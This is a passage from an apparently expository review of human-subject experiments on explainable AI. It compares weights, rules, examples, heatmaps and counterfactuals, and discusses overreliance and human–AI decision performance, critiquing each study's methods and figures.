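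The amount of information people saw also fits the overload theory poorly. In the fourth experiment, a formula with only two weights did the harm. If detail is the problem, eight visible weights should do more harm than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected the odd prices. They point out that people who saw eight weights did worst on the ordinary apartments. But those people strayed further from the model than the other groups, whereas on the odd apartments the supposed sign of overload was staying too close to it. The researchers also suggest that people may have strayed because the eight-feature model's negative weight for total rooms looked like a mistake.

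A third explanation is that the formula persuaded people. In a small preliminary study for the third experiment, participants took each apartment in turn, estimated its price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula soon began making first estimates close to the predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned the weights and adopted them. Someone who has accepted that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may notice all three bathrooms and still find $1.5 million reasonable. An experimenter could distinguish persuasion from overload by replacing the formula with an equally long but irrelevant text. If that text did as much harm, overload would be the better explanation.

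The size of the message's benefit is also uncertain. The researchers tested the effect of visible workings separately with and without the message, but finding a significant effect in only one case doesn't prove that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from their averages and test statistics suggests that the message shrank the gap on the larger apartment. On the smaller one, the gap fell from $110,000 to $50,000, which could be chance. Every odd apartment in the four experiments had too many bathrooms for its size and a price that was too high, so the results don't show whether visible workings would hide another kind of mistake, such as a model ignoring a leaking roof.

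### Other people and other models

The participants were lay people using a linear model, and the researchers list both points among the study's limitations. An estate agent would immediately notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, and might use the visible weights to work out why the price was wrong.

Part of the objection is easy to answer, because participants with a hidden model could not tell that it was linear. For them, it could have been a neural network. A formula with two weights is about as readable as a model can be, so if people fail to use it to catch a mistake, a more complicated display is unlikely to do better by default.

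Whether expertise helps is harder to settle. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had charts of a GAM, which has a separate curve for each feature. The other five had charts from SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the features.

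The researchers had built six problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything wrong there, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. One saw the jump and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists caught 2.5 of the six problems, and they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

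Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use, and few mentioned any suspicion. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what the score on any of the charts meant.

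Professionals in both studies missed faults despite having explanations, but no group worked without charts, so the results do not show whether the explanations made them miss more. There is some support for readable models. People with GAM charts read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP charts did, and were more doubtful of the model when the names were scrambled. Experience also helped, since people who had used machine learning for longer were more reluctant to deploy the model.

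Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), recruited people who worked in the field each model covered. In one study, 168 people from education used models that predicted which students would fail. In the other, 168 people from real estate used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one complex model, with or without SHAP charts. They predicted each model's output for one case and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

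On both tasks, people did about as well with the complex models as with the readable ones, and they rated the readable ones as more confusing. The decision tree caused particular trouble because many people assumed that the feature at the top, or one at the end of a branch, must be the most important. The 76 people who saw the housing tree were split almost evenly over which of three features was most important, even though they had also received a description of each feature's importance.

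That description weakens the comparison, because everyone received it, including the people with a complex model and no SHAP charts. Their model was therefore not a black box in the way the hidden apartment model was, and they could have answered the second question from the description alone. Each person also did each task only once per model, which makes real differences easy to miss. The study gives good reason to doubt that a formula or a tree diagram is self-explanatory, but it is weak evidence that complex models are equally easy to understand. It also didn't test whether people could catch a mistake.

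More recently, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested a nonlinear model in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Everyone learned that a model with an average error of 80 bicycles was available, and about half also saw its curves. Among those who had to choose between using the model and relying on themselves, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.72). Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

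People who saw the curves also made somewhat smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles compared with 116, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. Their participants saw the curves only once, before the task, and may not have studied them. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that showing people how a good model works does little to make them follow it. The experiment had no odd cases like the three-bathroom apartment, so it didn't test the finding about mistakes.

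None of these three studies repeats the crucial test with experts by giving estate agents or loan officers a model that is badly wrong on a few cases and checking whether visible workings help or hinder them. There is some reason to expect that visible workings would help people who have time and know what to look for. The Microsoft researchers saw at once from the model's weights that it overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design their odd apartments.

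## Rules, weights, examples and counterfactuals compared

The apartment experiments tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights, but not whether a rule, a similar case or a counterfactual would have helped them more. To compare techniques, experimenters explain the same model in several ways and give everyone the same task. No technique has consistently performed best. The best choice depends on the task, the patterns in the data, and whether people can still see the explanation when they answer.

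### Rules against weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim note in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) that studies comparing rules with weights have reached conflicting results. In forward simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues found that their Anchor rules helped people make more precise predictions with less effort. Hase and Bansal, however, found that LIME's weights helped more than rules did. Slack and colleagues (2019) found that people could work out a single output more easily from a decision tree than from a weighted formula.

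Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Precision covers only the predictions that people choose to make, whereas Hase and Bansal required an answer to every case. Slack and colleagues' result is also compatible with Bell and colleagues' finding that participants misread trees when they had to name the most important feature, because a person can follow one path through a tree without comparing the features.

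Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared the two techniques under more equal conditions. They trained one neural network to tell good wines from poor ones by measurements such as alcohol content, and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Each network used six features. They explained each network with two surrogates, a decision tree and a weighted sum with a multiplier for each feature. Each surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of the test cases, so the two explanations had equal fidelity on those cases. Participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about mushrooms.

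The researchers first interviewed 24 students, who thought aloud as they used the explanations. From these interviews, the researchers identified seven strategies. The table shows how each applies to the bank's refusal of Dana, whose estimated risk is 30%. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%.

| Task | Explanation | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Weights | Calculates roughly | Low income adds 12 points and missed payments add 6. The steady job takes off only 5, so she is probably above 20%. |
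| | Weights | Goes by impression | Her income is low and she has missed payments, so the bank probably refuses. |
| | Rules | Follows the path | Income under £40,000? Yes. Two or more missed payments? Yes. Refuse. |
| Change the output | Weights | Calculates backwards | The risk must fall by 10 points. If every extra £1,000 of income takes off two-thirds of a point, she needs £15,000 more. |
| | Weights | Adjusts by impression | Income matters a lot, so raise it until the risk seems low enough. |
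| | Rules | Crosses a threshold | Raise her income to just over £40,000. |
| | Either | Repeats an earlier change | Raise her income, as for the last applicant. |

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 340 people online, after turning away another 300 who failed the comprehension questions. Participants did a task about wine or mushrooms and received weights, a tree, or a random mixture of the two. Each made 40 predictions and then tried 40 times to change an output by editing one feature, for a total of more than 27,000 trials. Participants could see the explanation in half of the trials and had to rely on memory in the rest.

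When the rule tree was visible, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom network's outputs and 74.8% of the wine network's. From memory, accuracy was 63.9% for both networks. People given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. On mushrooms, people did better with rules than with weights when the explanations were visible (78.7% versus 65.6%). On wine, they did better with weights than with rules from memory (72.3% versus 63.9%), but the researchers report no significant difference when the explanations were visible. Larger trees and longer lists of weights also made no significant difference.

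Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that weights suited the wine data because its relationships are closer to straight lines. A weight can show that more alcohol means better wine, but not that a feature counts towards a type only when its value is in a middle range, which a tree can show with two thresholds. However, the mushroom tree also had two fewer end points, which may have made it easier to use.

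They also conclude that people can internalise weights more easily than rules, which may be why hiding the weights did no harm. Another possible reason is that people barely used the weights even when they were visible, and learned from the network's answers, which they saw after every prediction. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons because no group saw only the answers. The second is plausible for the mushroom task, where people who could see the weights did hardly better than people trying to remember a tree. Applying either explanation perfectly would have given a score of 90%.

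Changing an output was harder than predicting one. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while on mushrooms there was no significant difference. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for prediction, where guessing is right half the time. Rules may have done poorly on wine because the instructions were to change the feature "just enough", and people who had learned a tree made smaller changes than the others. A change that just crosses a tree's threshold may be too small to change the output of the network that the tree imitates. Similarly, the bank's if-then rule would no longer apply to Dana at an income of £40,001, but by the weights her risk would still be about 23%, and the bank would refuse her. Two surrogates can agree with a model equally often on existing cases and still differ in how well they show where its decisions change.

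### A program that imitates the reader

The main experiment recorded people's answers but not their strategies. To infer the strategies, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a program that imitates a person reading an explanation. It stores each weight and threshold as a separate memory, with a strength of

strength = ln(Σ 1/√t) − m + noise

Each *t* is the time since one of the program's past uses of the memory, and *m* is the number of mismatches between the memory and the program's query. The program retrieves a memory only if its strength is above a certain level. For example, a weight used 4 and 100 seconds ago has a strength of ln(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.51 before noise. If the program doesn't use it for another 96 seconds, the strength falls to −1.76. This helps explain why trees are hard to use from memory. The reader has to recall a feature, its threshold and the next branch several times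 in a row, and can't continue along the path if one recall fails.

The program then chooses a strategy by trading accuracy against time:

value = chance of matching the AI − γ × seconds taken

Here γ is the accuracy a reader would give up to save one second. In the wine simulations with explanations in view, going by impression matched the network 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree matched it 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. By this formula, the tree is better for anyone willing to give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy per second saved. The times depend on the researchers' assumptions, such as one second to read an item and two for each calculation.

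The accuracy figures for single strategies come from the program, not from people. On wine, averaged over trials with and without the weights shown, going by impression was right 73.3% of the time and rough calculation 48.1%. On mushrooms, rough calculation did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%, which the researchers attribute to smaller multipliers that make mental arithmetic easier. When the program had to change an output using rules, it repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials because this was fast, although it was the least accurate strategy. The program's results also support the explanation for why people had trouble with rules on wine. When the tree was shown, crossing a threshold changed the tree's output in 61% of simulated trials but the network's in 33%.

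The researchers compared the program's average accuracy with people's in 12 conditions. For predictions the correlation was .91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For changing outputs it was .72, with an error of 5.5 points. They had already adjusted three of the program's settings to fit each person's answers, so this shows that the program can reproduce people's results, not that it can predict those of new people. For people who used the mushroom tree, a much simpler program that followed the tree and made random slips scored better once the comparison penalised extra settings. The inferred strategies are therefore best treated as hypotheses. (A later section discusses simulated readers as a design tool.)

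### Two charts of the same kind

Even two methods that both produce weights can give different results. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) compared LIME with SHAP in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, showing LIME charts to 24 people with technical backgrounds and SHAP charts to 22. The charts explained a neural network that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5.

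Participants studied three explained homes and then answered questions about how the features affected the output for two new ones. They earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong answer. Total scores didn't differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.12), but the pattern did:

| New home | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly low-priced, according to the network | 5.4 | 8.2 |
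| Close to the boundary with another price class | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The fall for SHAP is notable because the borderline home came second, when practice should have helped. However, there was only one home of each type, and another borderline home might have been easier. People's impressions of difficulty were a poor guide to how well they did. Of the 20 people whom the researchers asked, 15 said the first home had been harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

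Participants next predicted the network's output for two homes it had misclassified. People with LIME were right in 20 of 48 cases and people with SHAP in 15 of 44. The researchers then showed them explanations of other borderline homes, both correctly and incorrectly classified, and repeated the questions. LIME users were then right in 31 cases and SHAP users in 23. LIME's total score was now significantly higher than SHAP's (p = 0.029), but its number of correct predictions was not (p = 0.20). Jalali and colleagues recommend showing borderline cases and mistakes. The advice is sensible, but no group repeated the questions without seeing the extra explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition.

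Participants' complaints suggest that some of the trouble came from the charts rather than the underlying methods. SHAP's charts changed scale from one home to the next, so a long bar could stand for a tiny effect. A designer could use the same scale for every home without changing any of the weights. LIME's charts gave different ranges for the same feature in homes of the same class.

### Which property does the task need?

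Experiments that compare explanation methods don't show why one performed best. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) note that for counterfactual simulation, LIME came out best in one earlier comparison, while Hase and Bansal got better results with their prototype model. A designer with a new task can't tell from these results which method to use, so Nofshin and colleagues varied the properties of explanations instead of the methods that produce them.

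All of their explanations were lists of weights. One version matched the AI as closely as possible near the case in question. The other versions did so only as far as an extra requirement allowed:

- A sparse explanation gives most features a weight of zero, so there is less to read.
- A robust explanation hardly changes between similar cases. For two cases *x* and *x′* with weights *w* and *w′*, the researchers measured |w − w′| ÷ |x − x′| and kept its largest value low.
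- A fourth version was both sparse and robust.

The researchers wrote the AI's formulas and chose ones for which these aims conflict. Simulated readers then did each task, which gave 17 predictions about which version would do better than another. To test these predictions, the researchers recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about 10 for each version of each task. Participants treated imaginary aliens and received the weights as advice from an "alien researcher". They studied 10 examples with the answers and then answered 30 questions.

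| Task | Expected to do best | Result across all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a doctor used a forbidden feature | Closest match | It beat every other version (p < 0.01) |
| Say whether a change would raise or lower a risk score | Robust | It beat the sparse version (p < 0.01) but not clearly the others |
| Predict a diagnosis | Closest match or sparse | The closest match beat the sparse and robust version (p = 0.01) |
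| Predict a diagnosis under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

The forbidden-feature result makes sense because a sparse explanation would probably leave out a small weight, even one that a compliance officer needs to see, such as a weight of 0.05 on gender in a bank's model.

A less exact explanation might help people judge large changes, because fidelity over a wide range of inputs then matters more than fidelity at one point. Suppose that the risk of default falls as income rises, but with small bumps, and that Dana's income of £30,000 is where one of these bumps begins. An explanation that matches the model closely at that point would indicate that more income counts against her. That is true for the next £500, but an increase of £15,000 would lower her risk. A robust explanation ignores the bump and describes the trend.

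Only 7 of the 17 predicted differences held across all participants, though none was significantly reversed. Among the better half of participants in each group, who the researchers believe had worked out how to use the explanations, 13 held. But dropping the lower half of every group also removes the people whom an explanation failed to help, and it narrows the spread of scores, which makes differences look more reliable. The better-half results therefore apply to people who cope well with an explanation rather than to the average reader.

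Participants' written descriptions of their strategies complicate the result for robust explanations. Some people given these explanations did well by ignoring them and working out from the 10 examples that, for instance, a rising pulse lowered the risk score. People with the other versions could have done the same but did so less often. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never seem to change are easier to ignore, which frees people to study the cases. If so, people with robust explanations may have done well partly because those explanations distracted them least. The experiment had no group without explanations, and such a group might have done just as well.

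### Two explanations at once

A designer might combine several techniques if each has its own strengths. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched a program that had learned by trial and error to maximise its score in a simple game, in which its tank had to attack one of the objects on a map. One group saw heatmaps of the objects that most affected the program's score estimates. Another saw reward bars, which split the estimated score for each move into parts, such as points for damaging enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

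The students predicted the program's move at each of 14 decisions, then saw the move along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the program worked. Only the group shown both reward bars and heatmaps gave significantly better descriptions than the group shown neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars seemed to contribute more than heatmaps. Eight students, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw in the program, which predicted penalties for hitting its own side even though it would never incur them.

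The same combination did not make students consistently better at predicting the program's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, students with neither explanation did best and those with both did worst. At one of these, a student without explanations correctly guessed that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while one with both tried to combine several factors and got it wrong. Reward bars helped where the program's behaviour was surprising. The program ignored enemy tanks that threatened friendly cities, and students who had seen the bars were more likely to predict this.

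Students who saw the bars, with or without heatmaps, reported higher mental demand than those who saw only heatmaps (p = 0.007). Students who saw both also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the two explanations would predict. However, they had up to four times as many rows of heatmaps as the heatmap group, because the program produced a set for each type of reward. The extra time pressure may therefore come from the number of heatmaps rather than from combining two techniques. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people request explanations when they want them, since at four of the decisions at least three-quarters of the students with no explanation predicted correctly.

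### Examples, heatmaps and the AI's mistakes

Whether an explanation helps can also depend on whether the AI is right. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked 631 people to predict which of two categories an image classifier had chosen for a photograph, such as "barn" or "flagpole". Their method, Bayesian teaching, selects examples by considering what a learner would conclude from them. A second neural network stands in for the learner:

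P(showing these examples) ∝ P(the learner gives the classifier's answer, given the photograph and these examples)

The program favours examples that would lead the learner to the classifier's answer. The same formula produces a heatmap when the program selects pixels instead of whole pictures.

People without explanations mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. They predicted 85.3% of its correct outputs but only 32.5% of its mistakes. With both helpful examples and heatmaps, people predicted 78.9% of the correct outputs and 44.0% of the mistakes. Overall prediction accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%.

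This improvement depends on the mix of photographs, two-thirds of which the classifier had got wrong. If people's accuracy on correct and on incorrect outputs stayed the same, the explanations would raise their overall accuracy only when the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower people's accuracy from about 80% to 75%. Much of the benefit came from making people more suspicious, which helps only when the classifier makes many mistakes.

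Across all conditions, heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct outputs. Well-chosen examples did better than random ones when the classifier was right, but the difference was not significant when it was wrong. Examples helped most with unfamiliar categories, plausibly because someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart can learn the difference from pictures of each. A heatmap that highlights a barn's weathervane suggests a mistake only to someone who already knows what a barn looks like. The program computed both kinds of explanation from the classifier's actual answer, so they may also have hinted at that answer.

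### Three explanations of a loan decision

All of these experiments asked people about the AI. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked 179 people to accept or reject loan applications themselves. Their research belongs to predictive process monitoring, which forecasts how an organisation's ongoing cases will end. They trained a model on records from a Dutch lender, to which they added some invented features, such as income and credit score. The next section covers a decision task about food in which Buçinca and colleagues compared rules with examples.

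Each participant judged four applications while seeing the model's prediction, then judged each again after seeing LIME weights, an Anchor rule or a counterfactual. The model was wrong about two of the four, so a participant who always followed it would make two correct decisions. The researchers told half of the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate. The table shows the average number of correct decisions before and after the explanation.

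| Explanation | Told 96% accurate | Told 63% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.14 → 2.21 | 2.13 → 2.45 |
| Rule | 2.27 → 2.23 | 2.39 → 2.52 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 2.39 → 2.84 |

Only counterfactuals brought a significant improvement, of 0.31 decisions across both halves (p = 0.002), and most of it came from people who believed the model was often wrong. Chae and colleagues suggest that these people read the explanations more critically. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped, since they found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, and counterfactuals the least satisfying.

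These results are tentative for several reasons. Nobody judged the applications twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come simply from reconsidering them. Weights brought an average gain of about 0.20 decisions, not far below the gain from counterfactuals, and the researchers didn't test the difference. They also ran 27 before-and-after tests and report no correction for multiple comparisons.

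The averages for the most successful group also contradict each other. This group saw counterfactuals and believed that the model was 63% accurate, and they reportedly agreed with it on an average of 3.48 of the four applications. The model was right about only two, so they must have agreed with at least 1.48 of its mistakes. That leaves at most 2.52 correct decisions, but the reported average is 2.84. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence that counterfactuals improve loan decisions.

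### Where each technique helped

In this table, "did not help" covers both worse results and the absence of a clear benefit.

| Technique | Task where it helped | Task where it did not help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Predicting the mushroom network's output with the tree in view | Changing the wine network's output | Bin Rawshan and colleagues |
| Weights | Predicting the wine network's output from memory; changing its output | Predicting the mushroom network's output | Bin Rawshan and colleagues |
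| LIME weights | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation, where the prototype model did better | Hase and Bansal |
| SHAP charts | Questions about a clear-cut home | Questions about a borderline home | Jalali and colleagues |
| Weights that match the AI closely | Detecting a forbidden feature | Judging the effect of a change | Nofshin and colleagues |
| Robust weights | Judging the effect of a change, though some people ignored them | Detecting a forbidden feature | Nofshin and colleagues |
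| Heatmaps with reward bars | Describing how a game-playing program works | Predicting some of its moves | Anderson and colleagues |
| Heatmaps | Predicting an image classifier's mistakes | Predicting its correct outputs | Yang and colleagues |
| Well-chosen examples | Predicting an image classifier's correct outputs | Predicting its mistakes | Yang and colleagues |
| Counterfactuals | Loan decisions by people told that the AI was 63% accurate (inconsistent figures) | Loan decisions by people told that it was 96% accurate | Chae and colleagues |
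| Anchor rules | Precise predictions of a model's output (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Loan decisions (Chae and colleagues) | As given |

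## From understanding a model to making better decisions

Most of the experiments so far asked people what the AI would output or what would change its output. A bank cares more about whether its officers lend to the right applicants. The third premise of the usual argument for explanations is that a better mental model lets people tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. If that is right, an explanation that helps people in forward simulation should also help them in a decision task.

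### The same plates, two different questions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave people both kinds of task with the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and the researchers made it give wrong answers for six plates. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so that participants could apply general knowledge about them, much as they would apply a rule. The other showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind on half of the plates.

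In the simulation experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations.

| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation: people who preferred this kind | 38% | 62% |
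| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Decision: people who preferred this kind | 63% | 37% |

Preferences reversed between the two experiments. In the decision task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they corrected more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates (p = 0.01). A mistake is easy to see when photographs of sweet potato fries appear next to a plate of churros. The simulation scores did not predict this advantage, but they did match overall accuracy in the decision task, which also didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

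Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention, because people must study an AI's explanation to predict the AI but can ignore it when judging a meal. When 11 more people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the simulation experiment. Talking may have made them look harder at the explanations. But they were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, while the others worked online, so their preference could also be due to who they were.

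Explanations improved decisions. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% with its answer and explanations (p = 0.02). The last comparison is between groups of 65 and only 19 people, and the test seems to have treated all 2,016 of their answers as independent, although each person gave 24. That makes the evidence look stronger than it is. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Anyone who copied all the AI's answers would have been right 75% of the time, so people with explanations only about matched the AI's own accuracy.

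### Larger experiments and pooled results

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) found no clear gain from explanations in an experiment with 300 people. Half used census data to judge whether someone had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an Anchor rule explaining it. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

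The income model was right about 84% of the time. Its predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). The reoffending model was right about 69% of the time, and neither its predictions nor its rules significantly improved on the 64% that people managed alone. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, which is the ability the third premise is about, but the rules didn't significantly strengthen it. Only 14 of the 200 people with a model beat that model's accuracy, and ten of those 14 had no explanation. The experiment had 50 people per group, and scores typically varied by about nine points from person to person, so it would often miss a benefit of two or three points.

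As with the fake hotel reviews, people can score better just by following an accurate AI more often. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. According to the summary in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and brought no improvement over the prediction alone. Fok and Weld report that people and AI together did appear to beat either alone on these tasks, but that this also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

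*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly call 370 studies. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different measures on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

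People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations. The evidence doesn't quite support that advice. The analysis compares experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It can't measure what explanations add because it doesn't compare people who saw an explanation with people in the same experiment who saw only the prediction.

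The relative skill of people and AI mattered far more. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
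|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people's knowledge of birds helped them catch the bird classifier's mistakes, and they may have needed little knowledge of the classifier.

People may also need to learn how often the AI is right, and on which cases. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see which experiments told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included conditions that did. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they got explanations without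 feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11).

Only 24 of the effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Feedback may not make explanations much more useful, however. Alufaisan and colleagues' participants received feedback on every case, and the rules still brought no clear benefit.

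Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers or similar models. *AutoAnalysis*, the same team's update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that AI agents found and read. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, based on the 171 effect sizes that allowed this comparison). This time, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this finding exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. It also has the same limitation as before, because a gain over people working alone includes the value of the AI's answer.

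### The price of checking an answer

These averages don't show why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. On this view, overreliance is often a choice rather than a failure to understand.

Suppose that the AI is wrong 20% of the time and that each error costs the user 10 cents. Even if checking catches and corrects every error, it saves an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents per case. More generally, checking pays only if

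cost of checking < chance of an error × cost of an error × share of errors that checking corrects

If checking takes 3 cents' worth of effort, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation that cuts the effort to 1 cent makes checking worthwhile, so overreliance should fall. An explanation that cuts it from 10 cents to 3 saves more effort but doesn't change behavior, because checking still takes more effort than it is worth. A cut from 1 cent to half a cent doesn't change behavior either, because people were already checking. The value of checking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, checking would be worth at most 0.2 cents, and people would have good reason to let its rare mistakes through.

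To test the idea, the researchers ran five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and the path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Some people got the path as written directions instead ("left, up, right"), which are much harder to follow.

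The table gives the main estimates on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means less overreliance, and an interval that excludes zero indicates a real difference.

| Change | Mazes | People compared | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | Medium | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
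| | Hard | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighting instead of written directions | Medium | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Hard | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze | Hard | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The highlighted path clearly helped only on hard mazes, where finding the way without it takes longest. It didn't clearly help on medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to. Written directions described the same path but were no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty. The effect of the bonus suggests that some overreliance was a choice, since people who couldn't find the mistakes would have gained nothing from trying harder.

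The last study measured how much people valued explanations. People chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower amount changed with each choice. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents. People gave up about 19 more credits, or just under 2 cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one.

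An exploratory study tried to make the AI's mistakes obvious by showing 15 people a path that turned blue after it went through a wall. None of them ever accepted a wrong exit. That is impressive even for such a small group, but it would be hard to copy in practice. A program that can colour the path after an illegal step can already detect its own mistake, so it could look for another exit instead of leaving the problem to the user.

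The account also fits the apartment experiments. The visible formula made it easier to work out the model's prediction, but people were going to see that prediction anyway. It did little to make it easier to work out what the apartment was worth.

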